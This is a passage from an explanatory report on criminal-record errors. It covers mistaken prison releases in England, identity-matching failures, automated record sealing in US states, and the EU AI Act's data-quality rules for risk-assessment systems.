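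Other releases did result from bad records or mistaken identity. Owens examined 35 cases in detail. According to Newswav, 15 involved a wrongly calculated sentence, seven a wrongly recorded outcome, and five mistaken identity. The last two groups, about a third of the cases, involved kinds of error that can also distort a criminal history. The Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2026) reports 179 mistaken releases in the year to March 2026, and the share could be different among all of them. Owens also found it hard to give many cases a single cause.

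In March 2025 a judge at Bexleyheath Magistrates' Court sentenced a person, whom the review does not name, to 20 weeks in prison. The clerk recorded a non-custodial sentence, so the person walked out of court the same day. An email that could have revealed the mistake went to the wrong prison, where nobody acted on it or forwarded it. The person was free for 255 days, and officials discovered the error only after the person returned to court for a new offense. Owens thinks the mistake would probably have stayed hidden without that offense.

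The identity cases are close to the invented ones about Reyes:

- One prisoner had court orders under both an alias and a birth name. When prosecutors dropped the case under the alias, the prison released the prisoner, because it had never received the orders issued under the birth name. The prisoner was free for 230 days and committed a theft in that time.
- In another case, a prison order had a different spelling of the surname from the one staff were using. Staff checking for other sentences missed it, and did not search for aliases as they should have. The prisoner was free for 15 days.
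- A father and son with the same name were defendants in the same case and had the same case number. A court granted the son bail, and Elmley prison released the father. The son's birth date was on the paperwork, but nobody noticed that it did not fit.

The first two are missed matches, and the third is a false match. Owens points out that mistaken identity could also keep someone in prison unlawfully, though that person would have a reason to complain.

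New software has not always helped. Court clerks told Owens that Common Platform, the courts' newer case system, was slow and unreliable. Clerks have to re-enter the result of an entire case even if only one part has changed, and the system has no function for checking whether the recorded outcome is right. They also have to copy information between Common Platform and the system that judges use, which can introduce mistakes at each hearing.

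Owens is almost certain that automatic links between court and prison systems would reduce the risk, and suggests using fingerprints to identify people at every stage from arrest to prison. Fingerprints could have connected the prisoner's alias to the birth name. They would not have helped in Bexleyheath, where everyone knew who the defendant was but the clerk entered the wrong sentence. In the father and son's case, scanning the father's finger would have prevented the mistake only if the bail order had also included a number linked to the son's prints.

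In the Ministry of Justice's *Releases in error* (2026), published in April, the government agreed to the recommendations that fall within its current budget period. *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* announces a digital identity, called Justice ID, and fingerprint or face checks for all prisoners at key points, including release. In *Correspondence from Dr Jo Farrar CB OBE, Ministry of Justice Permanent Secretary* (2026), Farrar told Parliament in May that current funding covers 28 of the 33 recommendations at least in part, and that trials of the biometric checks would start within six months. The other five recommendations depend on future budgets.

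### Records that should stay hidden

Sealing and expungement laws depend on the same record linkage as most of the remedies so far, but they aim to hide or erase part of a person's history rather than make more of it visible. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia have such laws or policies, according to Goggins and DeBacco.

Traditionally, a person had to apply to have a record sealed. Many who qualify never apply, perhaps because they do not know about the law or cannot afford a lawyer. Pennsylvania passed the first "clean slate" law in 2018, under which computers find eligible cases and seal them without an application. Connecticut and other states have since passed similar laws.

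Software that seals records automatically needs the outcome of each case. Suppose a state seals every arrest that ended in a dismissal, and its file contains 1,000 such arrests. If the file has outcomes for 73% of them, the software can find 730. The people with the other 270 arrests still have to apply, and may wrongly assume that the state has already sealed their records. The software could miss more than 270, because the outcomes of dropped cases are especially easy to lose.

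Before sealing a conviction, the software usually has to check for later offenses. Suppose a state seals a misdemeanor conviction after seven years without a new one. Dana Reyes has a theft conviction, followed three years later by another conviction under the name Dana Miller. If the software fails to link the two, it seals the theft conviction too early. If it instead links a stranger's conviction to her, it does not seal a record she has a right to have sealed, and she may never learn why.

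A state can choose which of these errors to risk. Requiring strong evidence before counting a later conviction against someone would wrongly deny sealing to fewer people, but it would also seal more records too early. That may be acceptable for petty theft but harder to justify for a violent offense.

Sealing a record in one file does not remove copies elsewhere. The FBI maintains 27% of the records available through the Interstate Identification Index, and the states maintain the rest. Where the FBI has its own copy of a state's record, someone has to notify the FBI of the sealing. The states' agreement on background checks excludes sealed records from those they share for job and license checks. However, a company that bought the court's data before the sealing may still sell the old version.

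Access to sealed records also varies by state. Twenty-six states let only repository staff see them. Six, including Massachusetts, Utah and Washington, let outside researchers see them for legally permitted purposes. A risk model trained on those records would be fitted to longer histories than officials can see.

Police policy in the United Kingdom is to keep some data on the Police National Computer until the person is 100 years old. According to the National Audit Office, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, thinks that applying this rule to everyone could be disproportionate in some cases. When HMIC visited Nottinghamshire Police, the force was keeping everything indefinitely. Keeping old records makes a person's history more complete, but it also means there are more records of other people that matching software could mistake for theirs.

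### The EU's rules on data quality

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the developers of risk scores. Many systems that help police assess whether someone will offend or reoffend count as high-risk under the Act. It bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Article 10 sets rules for the data that developers use to train and test high-risk systems.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must document where the data came from and how they cleaned and combined it. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which would let them compare linkage recall between groups.

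Article 10 does not mention record linkage or set a maximum rate of missed matches. But a developer who combined police and court files would find it hard to call the result complete without knowing how many matches the software missed. If the Act had applied to the Los Angeles model, its developers would probably have needed the accuracy figures they did not report.

The article covers the data used to develop a model, not the history that an official looks up for one defendant. For that history, the Act says the organization using the system must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. This standard is weaker and does not clearly cover a search that runs normally but misses a conviction. A fixed points table like the PSA may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

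The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for systems of this kind until December 2, 2027, at the latest, so they probably do not apply yet.
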